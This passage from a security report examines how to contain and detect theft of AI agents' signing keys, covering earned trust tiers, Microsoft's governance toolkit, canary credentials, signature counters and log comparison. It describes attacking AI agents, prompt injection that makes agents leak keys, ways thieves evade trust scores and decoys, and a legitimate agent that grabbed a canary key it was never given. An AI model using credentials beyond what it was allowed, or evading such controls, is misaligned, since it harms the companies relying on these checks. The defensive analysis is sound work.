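The agent's limit may also rise after the theft. Suppose the agent had spent 20 days at L3 when the thief copied its key. Ten days later the wait is over, the score is still above 80, and the authority moves the agent to L4 without needing anyone's approval. In the 21 days after the theft, the thief can take 10 × $5,000 + 11 × $200,000 = $2.25 million, more than twenty times what the thief could take if the agent stayed at L3.

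At L4 the penalties can stop a careless thief. Suppose the agent's score is 95 and the thief makes payments of $40,000, which don't count as probing because they are below the 85% line of $42,500. If the authority deducts 5 points for the size of each payment, the score falls to 75 after the fourth and the agent drops to L3. The thief has taken $160,000 and can take no more that day. If the thief makes the payments at night, and the authority counts the new recipient as a third anomaly, the 20-point penalty stops the theft after the first $40,000.

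A more careful thief could avoid all these penalties by placing 1,600 orders of $125. At ten orders a minute, that would take two hours and 40 minutes and use the full $200,000.

### Inherited reputation

The objection to any earned limit is that a thief who steals the key also gets the trust score that the honest agent earned with it. The honest agent has already served the waiting periods, so they delay only an attacker who starts with a new agent.

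An earned limit therefore makes the keys of the agents with the best records the most valuable to steal. Sharif's protocol lets anyone look up an agent's score, level and spending limits without logging in, and look up many agents in one request. A shop needs this information, but a thief with a hundred stolen keys can use it to find the agents at L4, and later to check whether their owners have revoked them.

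Sharif concedes that the protocol cannot tell a thief from the legitimate agent until the thief behaves unusually, and relies on the caps and the penalties to contain the loss. The caps do contain it, but a $5,000 cap would limit a thief equally well if an employee had set it instead of the score. The score adds automatic demotion, which can act within seconds at any hour. However, it also adds automatic promotion, which in the example raised the possible loss from $105,000 to $2.25 million. A company could keep the automatic demotions and require a person to approve each promotion.

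An attacker can also earn a reputation in order to abuse it, which Sharif calls trust farming. The attacker registers an agent, makes small honest payments until the agent reaches L4, and then commits fraud at the L4 limits. Sharif suggests that running a legitimate operation for that long may cost more than the fraud brings in, but this seems doubtful because the draft sets no minimum payment, and 60 payments of $1 would earn the full bonus. Payments between two agents of the same developer earn nothing, but an attacker could open two developer accounts under different names and pay the same money back and forth.

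A broader proposal, Sharif's *ATTP* (2026), slows trust farming. An agent needs at least 128 days and 625 successful actions to reach L4, and its owner must approve the last promotion by hand. The old limits apply for 24 hours after each promotion, and a single critical anomaly at L4 drops the agent to L2. The owner's approval is the best of these measures against theft because it would prevent the unnoticed promotion on day ten. But the dollar limits are unchanged, so a thief with an L4 key can still spend $200,000 a day.

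Sharif published ATTP in June 2026 to replace the first version of the payment draft. The draft's second version, published in August, still has the shorter waits, so a developer can't easily tell which rules to follow.

### Rules that conflict

The payment draft's rule for failed identity checks is one of several inconsistencies that affect how well the draft would work in a theft. If somebody claims to be the purchasing agent and returns a bad signature, the authority must lower the *purchasing agent's* score, by a recommended 10 points. An outsider who knows only the agent's identifier may therefore be able to demote it. Four bad signatures would take the score from 90 to 50, which is L2, where the cap is $500 a day and the agent needs $800. The agent can earn the missing points back with 20 successful orders, but the wait for promotion from L2 to L3 is 14 days, and the draft has no exception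 for an agent that was attacked.

Sharif rules out such an attack because only an agent's own developer can make payments from the agent, so an outsider cannot cause anomalies. But the draft also requires the authority to add each failed check to the agent's anomaly count. The problem is worse in Sharif's later proposal, where three failures in a row should suspend the agent until its owner has reviewed the case. Since a failed check is evidence about whoever failed it, the authority could warn the owner and slow further attempts from that source without changing the agent's score.

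The revocation provisions in Sharif's draft also conflict. The draft requires a revocation to take effect within one second, but it advises a shop that cannot reach the trust authority to reject new agents and rely on a stored copy of the trust level for agents it has verified before. That shop won't learn that the developer has revoked the purchasing agent, and the draft sets no expiry for the stored copy. A thief who can overload the authority, or strikes during an outage, can therefore keep buying from shops that have already verified the agent.

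Without the authority's running total, each shop also applies the daily cap separately, so the thief could spend $50,000 a day at L3 across ten shops that know the agent. ATTP instead refuses every action if nobody can evaluate the agent's trust, which prevents this overspending but also blocks legitimate purchases.

The penalty for inactivity is weaker than Sharif claims. An agent loses 10 points after 30 days without activity, 20 after 60 and 30 after 90. Sharif says the last step in effect "drops to L0", but this is true only of agents that had fewer than 50 points. An agent with 95 points falls to 65, which is still L3, with a limit of $5,000 a day. Forgotten agents are attractive to a thief because nobody is watching their orders.

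The penalty also disappears once the agent resumes activity, so a thief's first small purchase brings the score back to 95. The draft doesn't specify whether the return to L4 counts as a promotion. If it does, the thief has to wait 30 days; otherwise, the cap goes to $200,000 immediately. A safer rule would set an inactive agent's limit to zero until the owner reactivates the agent.

### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

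Microsoft (2026) launched the open-source Agent Governance Toolkit in April 2026. The toolkit also scores agents, but a higher score lets an agent take more kinds of action rather than access more money.

Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), a draft specification, defines a trust score from 0 to 1,000. A new agent starts at 500. Policy compliance and security behaviour each make up 25% of the score, output quality 20%, and efficiency and dealings with other agents 15% each. Agents scoring 900 or more are "verified partners", and those below 300 are "untrusted".

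A companion specification, Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), defines four execution rings, named after the privilege levels in a computer's processor. An "effective score" between 0 and 1 determines the agent's ring, and the type of action determines the ring required.

| Ring | How an agent gets in | Actions that require it | Default limit on requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never by score. A human engineer must vouch for the operation | Administration of the system | 100 a second |
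| 1 | Score above 0.95, plus a separate consensus | Changes that nobody can undo | 50 a second |
| 2 | Score above 0.60 | Changes that someone can undo, at least in part | 20 a second |
| 3 | Default for everyone else | Reading | 5 a second |

An agent may also use any ring with less privilege than its own. The effective score combines the agent's reputation with "environmental factors", but its definition includes no formula for converting a score out of 1,000. If the conversion were a simple division, a new agent with 500 points would be in ring 3, and a verified partner with 900 points would be in ring 2 and not allowed to take irreversible actions.

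At the top of the scale, this arrangement handles inherited reputation better than the payment draft does. A thief with the key of an agent that has an excellent score still needs the consensus for ring 1, and no score gives access to ring 0. The lower rings offer less protection. A supplier can usually cancel an order until it ships, so a $25 order and a $40,000 order both belong in ring 2. Reading the invoice archive belongs in ring 3, the least trusted, although nobody can undo a leak. By default, an agent in ring 3 has no network access, which would make it hard to send the invoices anywhere.

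But like other limits on the agent's side, the rings don't restrict a thief who uses a copied credential on another machine. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists as a remaining risk that the toolkit doesn't observe or revoke the credentials an agent keeps between tasks. The request limits also don't cap spending. At ring 2's limit of 20 requests a second, a thief could place more than 1.7 million orders a day.

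By default, Microsoft deducts 2 points for every hour since the last sign of good conduct, so inactive agents lose trust much faster than in Sharif's draft. With the simple conversion, an agent with 900 points would fall out of ring 2 in just over six days, and a forgotten agent's key would soon be of little use to a thief. But each good signal adds 5 points, and a thief can supply those signals. The decay also penalizes agents that work only office hours. They would lose 128 points in the 64 hours from Friday at five to Monday at nine, so they could hardly stay above 950.

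Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* describes a different system under the same name. The score has four components, and an agent with a verified human sponsor starts at 600. The score doesn't decay in the first week and loses only 2 points a *day* after that. A verified partner's score can never decay below 700, so a thief who finds its key after a year would still have a trusted agent. The guide has some good protections against manipulation: a score can rise by at most 50 points a day, and an agent must wait seven days before promotion to a higher tier.

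Microsoft's tutorial *Execution Sandboxing* allows an agent in ring 2 only 100 calls a minute, a twelfth of what the specification permits. The specification also includes a quarantine for misbehaving agents, but the reference code records the quarantine without enforcing it. An operator who relies on any of these limits would have to test whether the installed version enforces them.

### Earned tiers or tiers fixed by the task

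A good record is evidence that an agent has used its allowance properly, but it doesn't show that the agent needs a larger one. The purchasing agent orders about $800 of supplies on an ordinary day, whether it started last month or two years ago. At L4 it could spend 250 times that much, and so could a thief who stole its key. The company gains nothing from most of this allowance.

Some designs keep the two ideas separate. The toolkit can give each agent a list of permitted tools in addition to its ring, so even an agent with an excellent score cannot use a tool its job doesn't require. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, separates the tier an agent gets at registration from a score for its later behaviour.

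Permissions can also be set for a single task. Microsoft (2026) describes a scheme for groups of agents in which an agent declares the actions it plans to take, a person or system approves the plan, and a toolkit checks each action against the plan. A thief could also declare a plan, so the protection depends on who approves it. One setting allows an unplanned action and then lowers the agent's trust score, which is too late if the action was a payment to the thief.

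For its own agents, the purchasing company could combine both kinds of limit by applying the smaller one:

cap = the smaller of (cap for the task, cap for the score).

With a task cap of $5,000 a day, the promotion on day ten of the theft doesn't raise the spending limit, and the thief can take at most $105,000 in 21 days instead of $2.25 million. The score can still lower the cap if the thief behaves oddly. The company could also set a task limit of $2,000 per order, so that an agent at L4 can buy the toner without being allowed to make a $50,000 payment.

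Under Sharif's waiting periods, the purchasing agent could order only $50 a day in its first week and $500 a day for the next two weeks, so employees would have to place the remaining orders. A company that has tested the agent properly could skip this stage, start it at the full task cap, and use the score only to lower that limit.

A shop that doesn't know the company can't judge what the agent's task requires, so basing the limit on an earned score is better than giving every stranger the same large limit. The company could improve on this by telling the shop, in a statement signed with a key the agent doesn't hold, that its agent never needs more than $5,000 a day.

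## Decoy credentials and other tripwires

Caps and trust scores limit what a thief can take each day, but the thief can keep taking it until someone notices. METR's attacker had about three weeks. A company can shorten that time by leaving a fake credential beside the real ones and monitoring it for use.

### From planting to alarm

The purchasing company could set up a canary credential as follows.

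1. An employee generates an ordinary key pair and registers the public key with the ordering service under a name such as "senior-buyer-11". The service marks the entry as a decoy and gives it a cap of zero.
2. The employee saves the secret key on the purchasing agent's server, in a file where malware usually looks for keys, and notes the location. Every server gets a different canary.
3. None of the company's programs uses the key. If an order arrives with a valid signature from senior-buyer-11, the ordering service refuses it with an ordinary error message and alerts the company.
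4. The company looks up where it planted that canary, which shows which server the thief has reached, and revokes the real keys stored there.

The decoy mark must stay at the ordering service, because a thief who got into the agent's server could read it there. If a mistake in step 1 made the service treat senior-buyer-11 as a normal senior buyer, the company would have left thieves a working key worth $10,000 a day.

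A decoy signing key, or canary, is easy to make convincing because it is a genuine key that differs from the others only in the service's register. An attacker can't identify it by studying the key itself, though its file name or date might reveal it.

The alarms are normally reliable because nobody has a legitimate reason to use the canary. There is no buyer called senior-buyer-11, so an order under that name can't be routine, whereas forty orders in a minute could come from a thief or a stock count. The company can interpret the alarm without knowing what normal behaviour looks like.

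The idea is much older than AI agents. A honeypot is a system with no working purpose, set up to attract intruders, so any contact with it is suspicious. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes how later designs extended this to data. One example is honeywords, which Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest presented in 2013. A website stores these fake passwords along with each user's real one. Someone who steals and cracks the password file can't tell which password is real, and a login with a fake one reveals the theft.

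### Decoys that suit agents

The simplest decoy for an agent is a fake key in its configuration. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes a free tool for automated build and test jobs from Tracebit, a company that sells canaries. The tool puts fake Amazon cloud keys and SSH keys into environment variables and the usual credential files. The Nx malware and the Shai-Hulud worm searched machines for such credentials, so they would probably have taken the fakes along with the real ones.

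A fake high-tier agent can also work as a decoy when the thief doesn't have its key. Suppose a thief controls a routine buyer and looks for a senior buyer to place a large order. If the company's internal directory lists a fake agent called senior-buyer-11, the thief may send it a request. No real agent needs anything from senior-buyer-11, so the request can trigger an alarm.

A company can also offer a fake tool or endpoint, such as an MCP server with a tool that returns fake cloud credentials. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) describes a decoy of this kind run by Amazon. The attacker requested the list of tools and, within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions, used the credential tool to take the fake credentials. It tested them within ten seconds and carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes. Amazon concluded with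 moderate confidence that the attacker was an autonomous agent, because a person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools and a fixed script couldn't have used them.

Decoys on the open internet raise far more alarms than decoys inside a company. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* summarises an experiment with an open decoy MCP server between May and July 2026. About 1,000 sources reached the server, but only 24 exploited it. Attackers later used three of the stolen credentials on a live Amazon account. The summary is second-hand and doesn't name the researchers, so the numbers are hard to check. Still, a company that wants to detect thefts from its own systems should keep its decoys where passing scanners can't reach them.

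### The chance of picking a fake

Suppose the purchasing agent's server holds *n* real credentials and *k* fake ones, and a thief tries *m* different ones at random. There are C(*n* + *k*, *m*) ways to choose *m* credentials from the whole set, and C(*n*, *m*) of these include only real ones. The probability that the thief tries at least one fake is therefore

P(hit) = 1 − C(*n*, *m*) / C(*n* + *k*, *m*).

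With five real credentials, five fakes and two tries, this is 1 − 10/45, or about 78%. The table shows other cases with five real credentials.

| Fakes | 1 try | 2 tries | 3 tries | 5 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 33% | 50% | 83% |
| 5 | 50% | 78% | 92% | 99.6% |
| 15 | 75% | 95% | 99% | 99.99% |

The thief may use a real credential before reaching a fake. If the thief tries *n* real credentials and *k* fakes in random order, each real credential has a 1/(*k* + 1) chance of coming before every fake, so the thief uses an average of *n*/(*k* + 1) real credentials before the alarm. With five real credentials, that average is 5/6 if there are five fakes and about 0.3 if there are 15. The caps still matter, because a script can empty a $500 bucket in the seconds between the first try and the second.

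A thief who tests every stolen credential is certain to set off the alarm on any decoy among them. The operation that hrbrmstr observed came close to doing this, using a script that tried each stolen credential within ten seconds.

The formula overstates the chance when the thief has clues about which credentials are real. A configuration file might show which key the agent uses for the ordering service, or an intruder on the server might watch the agent sign an order. Tracebit warns that AI attackers can search large amounts of data for canaries that don't match their surroundings or haven't been accessed for six months. If such clues rule out four of the five fakes, the chance of a hit in two tries falls from 78% to 33%. The company should therefore replace its canaries when it replaces its real keys, and give both the same kinds of names.

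The thief's preferences can also raise the chance. One who looks for the most powerful key will probably start with senior-buyer-11.

In June 2026 Tracebit measured how often AI attackers touched canaries in 951 attack runs on a live Amazon cloud environment. Of the agents that gained administrator rights, 95.9% touched a canary before their first critical action. The median time to the first touch was under two minutes. Telling the agents that there might be decoys reduced full compromises from 20% to 3%, so a company might benefit from letting attackers know that it uses canaries. However, Tracebit sells canaries and ran the test in its own environment.

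### Four tests with a control group

It is harder to show that decoys prevent theft than to show that attackers touch them. Ghifiardi, an independent researcher in Jakarta, compared a system with decoys to one where ordinary security measures had already closed the leak. The target was a mock service whose invented records anyone with the right key could export.

In an exploratory test, a debug page on the service leaked the real key. Ghifiardi placed the decoys elsewhere, using an outdated internal interface, listed where an attacker would find it, and a backup file with a canary key. In one variant, the interface also returned endless further pages to waste the attacker's time. The attacker was a language model with 9.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a local computer. In both variants, it read the real key on the debug page and exported the records in six requests without touching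 a decoy. Each variant had only one session, so this is only an example, but the result makes sense because an attacker with a working key has no reason to look for another.

For the main test, Ghifiardi moved the bait to the debug page. A smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, attacked the service 20 times under each of three conditions. It had the addresses of the debug page and the export function from the start.

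| What the debug page returned | Sessions with a successful export | Sessions in which the attacker lost access |
|---|---|---|
| The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| "Not found" | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak stopped every export, and the canary prevented nothing further. It did let the service identify and block the attacker in 19 of the 20 sessions. In the remaining session, the model tried a credential that the service didn't recognise and then ran out of turns.

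Ghifiardi concludes that hardening did the preventive work. This is right for the test, but the test couldn't have come out any other way. Hardening alone had already reduced the exports to zero, so the canary had nothing left to prevent. A more informative test would leave a second leak open and measure how often the canary stops the attacker before the attacker finds it. (With only 20 sessions, zero exports is also compatible with a true success rate of up to 16%.)

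A third test, on Google's cloud, came closer to key theft because Ghifiardi gave the attacker a valid token. The attacker was a fixed script instead of a language model. It logged in to a decoy server running OpenCanary, an open-source honeypot program, which triggered an alert to the gateway in front of the records. The gateway then began refusing the attacker's requests, even though the token was still valid. The first refused export came at most 303 milliseconds after the login attempt began. Meanwhile, a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests.

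The gateway accepted alerts only with a valid signature and a recent timestamp, and it rejected repeats. Without these checks, an attacker could cut off honest agents by sending false alerts. But the gateway identified the attacker by network address, and a thief with a copied key can sign from another address. The purchasing company would also have to revoke the key, which can take much longer than 303 milliseconds if several services accept that key.

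In the fourth test, groups of AI agents attacked the service while one legitimate agent used it. In one run, three of the five attackers used the canary and lost access 39 to 59 seconds after the service showed it to them. The other two kept their access. No attacker exported any records, but this is weak evidence that the defence works, because all 90 attempts in that run went to an address that didn't exist. In another run, the legitimate agent used the canary.

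All four tests used a single mock target, the language models involved were small, and one author designed both the attacks and the defences. A larger model might recognise the canary or find a leak that Ghifiardi overlooked.

### Legitimate agents that take the bait

The legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it opened the debug page, found the canary, used that instead, and lost access. An ordinary program would have kept using the key in its settings. An AI agent may try any credential that looks useful, so an alarm from a canary that AI agents can read is weaker evidence of theft.

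Even a low rate of such mistakes would matter, because thefts are rare. Suppose the purchasing company expects a thief to touch one of its canaries once in ten years. If each of its 100 agents has a 1% chance per year of trying a canary by mistake, the company will get about one false alarm a year. Only one alarm in eleven would then come from a theft. Nobody knows the real rate. In Ghifiardi's tests, three legitimate agents ran on a language model. One tried the canary, one saw it and left it alone, and one ran out of time.

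The company can avoid most of these mistakes by not letting the model choose a key. With a separate signer, as in Ganesan's design, the model has no key of its own to swap for a canary. But a model that can run code could still read the canary file and sign an order with the fake key.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by placing instructions on a product page that tell the purchasing agent to use the key in a certain file. If that key is a decoy and the company revokes the agent's real key after every alarm, the attacker can stop the agent from purchasing without stealing anything.

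The response should therefore be easy to undo. When a client uses the canary, Ghifiardi's gateway blocks it for 15 minutes. The purchasing agent places about four orders an hour on an ordinary day, so a false alarm would delay about one order. At night, when the alarm might go unchecked for longer than 15 minutes, the company could block the agent until morning with little disruption, because the agent doesn't normally order then.

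A canary alarm should trigger some blocking automatically, before an employee responds. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) reports on 773 test attacks by seven AI models. With only standard canaries, 70 of 71 runs reached at least one of the attacker's objectives, 41 of them within five minutes. The canaries raised alarms, but an employee who responded ten minutes later would usually have been too late.

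Tracebit also tested decoys meant to mislead the attacker. One was a fake security report that described the real targets as canaries. With it in place, four of the models reached an objective in 2 of 40 runs, down from 39 of 40. With nine such decoys in place at once, 13 of 70 runs across all seven models still succeeded. Eight of those were among the ten runs by OpenAI's Astra. Tracebit found more capable models harder to deceive. Like hostile text, a false report could mislead the company's own agents.

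### Calibrated canaries

Canaries can also reveal that an agent is leaking its credentials before anyone uses them. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) put fake credentials into the text an agent reads and scan its answers for them. If hostile text causes the agent to reveal the credentials it can see, a fake one may appear in the answer.

Passwords and API keys are harder to fake than signing keys because they often follow recognisable patterns. The researchers count how often each character follows another in real credentials of a given type, add random noise to the counts, and generate fakes with similar frequencies. The noise protects the real credentials by limiting how much any one of them can influence the fakes, but the researchers point out that this doesn't prove the fakes look real. They list several tests for that, including a classifier trained to spot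 fakes, but give no results.

"Calibrated" refers to the alarm threshold. The detector scores each answer by how closely it resembles a leak. The researchers run it on a sample of harmless answers and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, such as 1%, would raise an alarm. The method works as long as later harmless answers resemble the sample. In a small test, 99.8% of harmless answers stayed below the threshold, against a target of 99%.

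If the agent leaks one credential at random, the researchers calculate the chance of detecting it as

*k*/(*n* + *k*) × (1 − β),

where β is the chance that the detector misses a fake in the answer. For a single try, this is the earlier formula with an allowance for misses. Their detector caught 99% of the fakes that appeared, so with five real and five fake credentials the chance is 49.5%.

The detector did much worse on a wider range of attacks, catching only 30% of single-message attacks from public test collections, though with almost no false alarms. A text search may miss a credential that an agent has encoded or written backwards. A canary detector caught 6% of 50 invented conversations that leaked a secret a little at a time. The researchers' full system, which also examines the model's internal activity, caught 94% of the single-message attacks. But a company that rents its model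 from a provider usually has no access to that activity.

A more serious gap for agents with tools is that the prototype scans the agent's written answers but not the structured requests the agent sends to tools, which is where agents mostly use credentials. Hostile text could make the agent pass a key to an outside tool undetected. Chauhan and Revankar recommend scanning those requests too, before the agent's software sends them. Neither scan would catch malware that copies the key file directly.

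### Amazon's decoy network

Amazon runs decoys on a much larger scale to study attackers across the whole internet. Its MadPot network has tens of thousands of fake systems. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports that MadPot records about 2 billion hostile interactions a day. The median time before a new decoy recorded its first attack on AI software fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes by 2026.

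In *Amazon Threat Intelligence observes threat actors running cybercrime campaigns with ARTEX AI agents* (2026), Moses writes that MadPot's decoys received requests from attacking agents between 3 October and 5 November 2026. The requests included the agents' operating memory from attacks run with ARTEX, the open-source attack program.

A language model typically keeps nothing between requests, so an agent's software resends the agent's instructions and notes with every request. According to Cybernews, the decoys looked like popular services for accessing language models. Agents that used the decoys to run their attacks therefore sent Amazon their plans and notes.

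The records named hundreds of targets, and Amazon notified customers who might be affected. So a company can learn of a possible theft from someone else's decoys. In one campaign, the operators told their agents to grade every stolen credential by whether it worked and what it could reach. To do this, an agent has to try the credentials, including any canaries among them.

The notes are less reliable as evidence of what the agents achieved. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) reports that Amazon couldn't verify the agents' claims about systems outside its own monitoring. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) gives reason to doubt such claims. It describes another ARTEX campaign, which earned its operator nothing, in which agents sometimes mistook a successful reply from a server for a successful theft of cryptocurrency.

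Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that the security company Symantec used a fake AI service to capture another attacking agent's full instructions in the summer of 2026. The agent had about 74 tools for tasks such as scanning the internet and stealing databases. Both discoveries depended on attackers using strangers' AI services, so a thief who pays for a model or runs one at home would send nothing to these decoys.

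### A thief who needs only one key

Decoy credentials don't detect a thief who already has the real key and uses no other credential. When METR's agent revealed its API key, a canary key on the same server would have helped only if the agent had also revealed the canary and the attacker had tried it. Decoys also don't detect an intruder who gets the signer to sign with the real key, or hostile text that gets the agent to place a bad order.

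The company can cover part of this gap by planting decoys among the things the real key can reach and raising an alarm when one is opened. Suppose it adds 200 fake invoices to the 20,000 real ones in its archive, from invented suppliers that the purchasing agent never has a reason to look up. A thief who reads invoices at random will open about 100 real ones on average before the first fake, which takes about two days under the archive's cap of 50 invoices a day. Over 54 hours the thief can open 150 invoices, and the chance that at least one is fake is about 78%. Without the cap, the thief could copy the whole archive within minutes, and the alarm would go off too late to save the real invoices.

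The dummy supplier in the ordering service's catalogue works in the same way, and an attractive price on easily resold goods would make it better bait. But a thief who has studied the agent's past orders can avoid both decoys by searching only for approved suppliers and repeating the agent's usual purchases with a new delivery address. To detect that thief, the company has to notice that two users are signing with the same key.

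## Detecting a second user of the same key

A thief and the real agent each sign requests without knowing what the other has signed. If each request must follow on from the previous one, their requests will eventually conflict, and the service can conclude that the key probably has two users. Where this check isn't possible, the company has to judge from the agent's behaviour, which is much less reliable.

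### Signature counters

The simplest way to link each request to the one before it is to number them. The signer adds one to a counter for each signature and includes the number in the signed text. The ordering service stores the highest number it has accepted and checks that the next one is higher.

Suppose a thief copies the purchasing agent's key just after the agent has signed order number 41.

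1. The thief signs a fraudulent order with number 42. The service has seen numbers only up to 41, so it accepts the order and records 42.
2. A quarter of an hour later, the real agent needs toner. Its own counter still stands at 41, so it also signs its order with number 42.
3. The service finds that 42 is no higher than the number on record, refuses the order and raises an alarm.

If the thief skips ahead and signs an order with number 1,000, the service accepts it, but the agent's next order has number 42 and still sets off the alarm.

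W3C's *Web Authentication*, the standard behind passkeys, includes a counter of this kind so that websites can detect copied keys. The standard calls a number that fails to rise "a signal, but not proof" of copying, because the device may be faulty or the website may have processed two logins out of sequence. Such a number also doesn't show who sent the request, and in the example the service refuses the genuine order.

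The purchasing agent could easily cause such a false alarm. When it places forty orders in a minute, number 43 may arrive before number 42. The service can allow for this by accepting a skipped number that arrives within a few seconds, provided nobody has used it. It should also compare the contents of orders with the same number. An exact copy of order 42 probably means the agent's software resent it after losing the reply. Two different orders numbered 42, both with valid signatures, mean that there are two signers or that one signer reused the number by mistake, perhaps because an employee restored the server from a backup.

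Counters have a poor record with passkeys. ImperialViolet's *Signature counters* (2023), a blog post about the standard, reports no known case of a counter detecting an attack. The few websites that check the counter treat a mismatch as a temporary error, so a thief can add one to the counter and try again. Miller (2026), who maintains two passkey software libraries, also doubts that any website enforces the counter meaningfully.

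This record probably understates how useful counters could be for agents. A passkey is difficult to copy from a hardware device, and its owner may log in only once a week. An agent's key may sit in an ordinary file, and the purchasing agent signs about four orders an hour, so copies are more likely and collisions come sooner. In Ganesan's design for an agent's signer, the service revokes the key when the counter fails to rise. This stops the thief from trying again, but restoring an old counter value from a backup would also get the key revoked and stop the company's purchasing.

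A counter can't detect a second user of the key while the real agent is idle. If a thief starts using the key on Friday evening and the agent doesn't sign anything until Monday morning, the collision won't appear until then. The company can shorten the wait by having the agent sign a harmless request, such as a stock lookup, every ten minutes, day and night.

If three ordering services accept the purchasing agent's key but don't share a counter, and the agent uses only one of them, a thief can place orders at the other two without causing a collision. Using a separate key for each service prevents this, but each key also needs its own counter. If the signer numbers the signatures from all its keys in one sequence, an ordering service might see 41, 47 and 53, and a thief who has been watching the agent could use the numbers in between.

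A counter doesn't reveal an intruder with signer access, because the intruder and the agent draw numbers from the same counter and their numbers never collide. If a company runs several copies of an agent with one key, the copies' numbers collide even without an intruder. ImperialViolet notes that this is why passkeys shared between a person's devices never have a counter.

### Refresh tokens that work only once

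Agents that use OAuth often hold a short-lived access token and a refresh token, which they exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. A thief who copies the refresh token can do the same.

The IETF's security guidance for OAuth, RFC 9700, describes refresh token rotation, in which each refresh token works only once. Suppose the thief copies refresh token R1 and exchanges it before the agent does. The server cancels R1 and gives the thief a replacement, R2. When the agent later presents R1, the server detects the reuse and cancels R2 too. If the agent goes first, the thief's attempt to use R1 has the same effect. The server can't tell which of the two presented the cancelled token, so it locks out both, and the agent needs a new authorization.

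For clients that cannot keep a secret of their own, the guidance requires either rotation or tokens bound to a key, as with DPoP. It acknowledges that binding loses its value once an attacker has both the token and the key, whereas rotation could still reveal a second user. An operator can use both methods.

But a thief with the signing key may not need the agent's refresh token. If the key alone is enough to start a new session, the thief gets a separate chain of tokens that never overlaps with the agent's. To catch this, the server would have to allow each key only one session and raise an alarm when somebody starts a second.

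Legitimate software can also reuse a token. Lucid's *Avoiding false positives in OAuth 2.0 refresh token theft detection* (2023) gives the example of a web app open in two browser tabs. When the access token expires, both tabs present the same refresh token. The server treats the second request as theft and revokes the app's access. An agent that works on several tasks in parallel could cause the same false positive.

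Auth0's *Failed Token Exchange Occurs When Reusing an Older Refresh Token* describes a login service that accepts the most recently replaced token again for a short leeway period, but cancels the whole chain of tokens if a client presents any older one. The leeway also helps a thief who uses a copied token before the period ends. An agent is safer if a single component fetches the tokens for all its tasks.

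### Signatures that reveal a copy

*Cryptographic Tamper Evidence* (Itkis, 2003) builds a check for copied keys into the signature scheme itself. An extra procedure, Div, takes two signatures and determines whether a forger made one of them. It works even if the forger has secretly learned everything the signer knows, and it needs no logs or special hardware. Like a counter, Div may not reveal which signature is forged. It also needs signatures from both the real agent and the forger, so it can't detect the forger while the real agent is idle.

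A signer can make even a forger who has copied all its secrets detectable by continually creating new ones. As a simplified example, suppose the purchasing agent's signer adds a fresh random number to every order and repeats the one from the previous order. A thief who copies the signer's memory after order 41 knows the random number in that order. Once the agent has placed order 42, the thief cannot sign an order that correctly follows it, because the thief does not know order 42's random number.

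The service would then refuse the thief's first order, whereas with a plain counter the thief can guess a high number and have an order accepted. Since the agent orders about every 15 minutes during office hours, a thief would have to use the copy almost immediately to avoid this. If the thief orders first, the agent's next order won't follow correctly and will set off the alarm.

The protection fails if the thief can still read the signer's memory, because the thief then sees each new random number. A lost order or a restored backup breaks the sequence, so the agent and the service need a safe way to restart it.

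### Comparing the signer's log with the service's

After an alarm, the company still has to find out which orders were fraudulent. *Addressing the Problem of Undetected Signature Key Compromise* describes why this is hard with ordinary signatures. If the purchasing company disputes an order, the ordering service can't easily tell whether a thief signed it or the company signed it and now wants to avoid paying.

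The company can find the fraudulent orders by comparing two logs. Its signer records a fingerprint of every request it signs, and the ordering service records a fingerprint of every request it accepts. Then

forged requests = requests in the service's log that are missing from the signer's log.

A request usually appears only in the signer's log because the connection failed or the service refused it, which is harmless. Several such requests in a row are worth investigating, though, because an intruder with access to the signer might be collecting signatures to use later.

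Ganesan's design would provide a suitable log. The signer records each action it signs or refuses, and signs the records with a separate "evidence key". Each record depends on the one before, so deleting one leaves a detectable gap. Every signed request also contains a fingerprint of the latest record, so the services have independent evidence of what the log contained. A thief who copied only the agent's key could not add matching records. Nobody has fully built this part of the design either.

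Comparing logs works even while the agent is idle, and it covers every service that shares its log. How much money it saves depends on how often the company compares them. Suppose a thief copies the purchasing agent's key at 5 p.m. on a Friday and starts ordering at once. The agent has the $500 bucket that refills at $50 an hour, and its next order is at 9 a.m. on Monday. Suppose also, for the table, that the service refuses the key as soon as the alarm goes off.

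| Check | Longest time until the alarm | Most the thief can take |
|---|---|---|
| Counter alone | 64 hours | $3,700 |
| Comparing logs every midnight | 7 hours | $850 |
| Comparing logs every hour | 1 hour | $550 |
| Counter, with a harmless signed request every ten minutes | 10 minutes | $508 |

Even the fastest check in the table leaves the initial $500 exposed. The service could avoid that by checking each order against the signer's log before accepting it, but purchasing would then stop whenever the log was unreachable.

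Comparing logs doesn't reveal prompt injection or an intruder who has access to the signer, because the bad orders appear in both logs. An intruder who can write to the signer's log can also hide orders placed with a copied key.

### Behaviour as evidence

For the cases that these checks miss, the company or the service can look for requests that are out of character.

| Signal | The purchasing agent's habit | What might give a thief away |
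|---|---|---|
| Volume | About four orders an hour | An order every second |
| Timing | Weekdays from nine to five | Orders on a Saturday night |
| Location | One company server | An unfamiliar network address |
| Recipients | A few known delivery addresses | A new delivery address |
| Sequence | Stock lookup, price comparison, order | An order without any lookup |

Some of these habits are regular enough for the service to turn into fixed rules. If the agent always runs on one server, the service can refuse its key from any other network address. This is a strong defence against a thief who has copied the key to another machine, but it doesn't stop an intruder on the agent's own server. The rule is also harder to apply to an agent in the cloud, whose address may change every day. A rule against new delivery addresses would stop most thieves who want the goods themselves.

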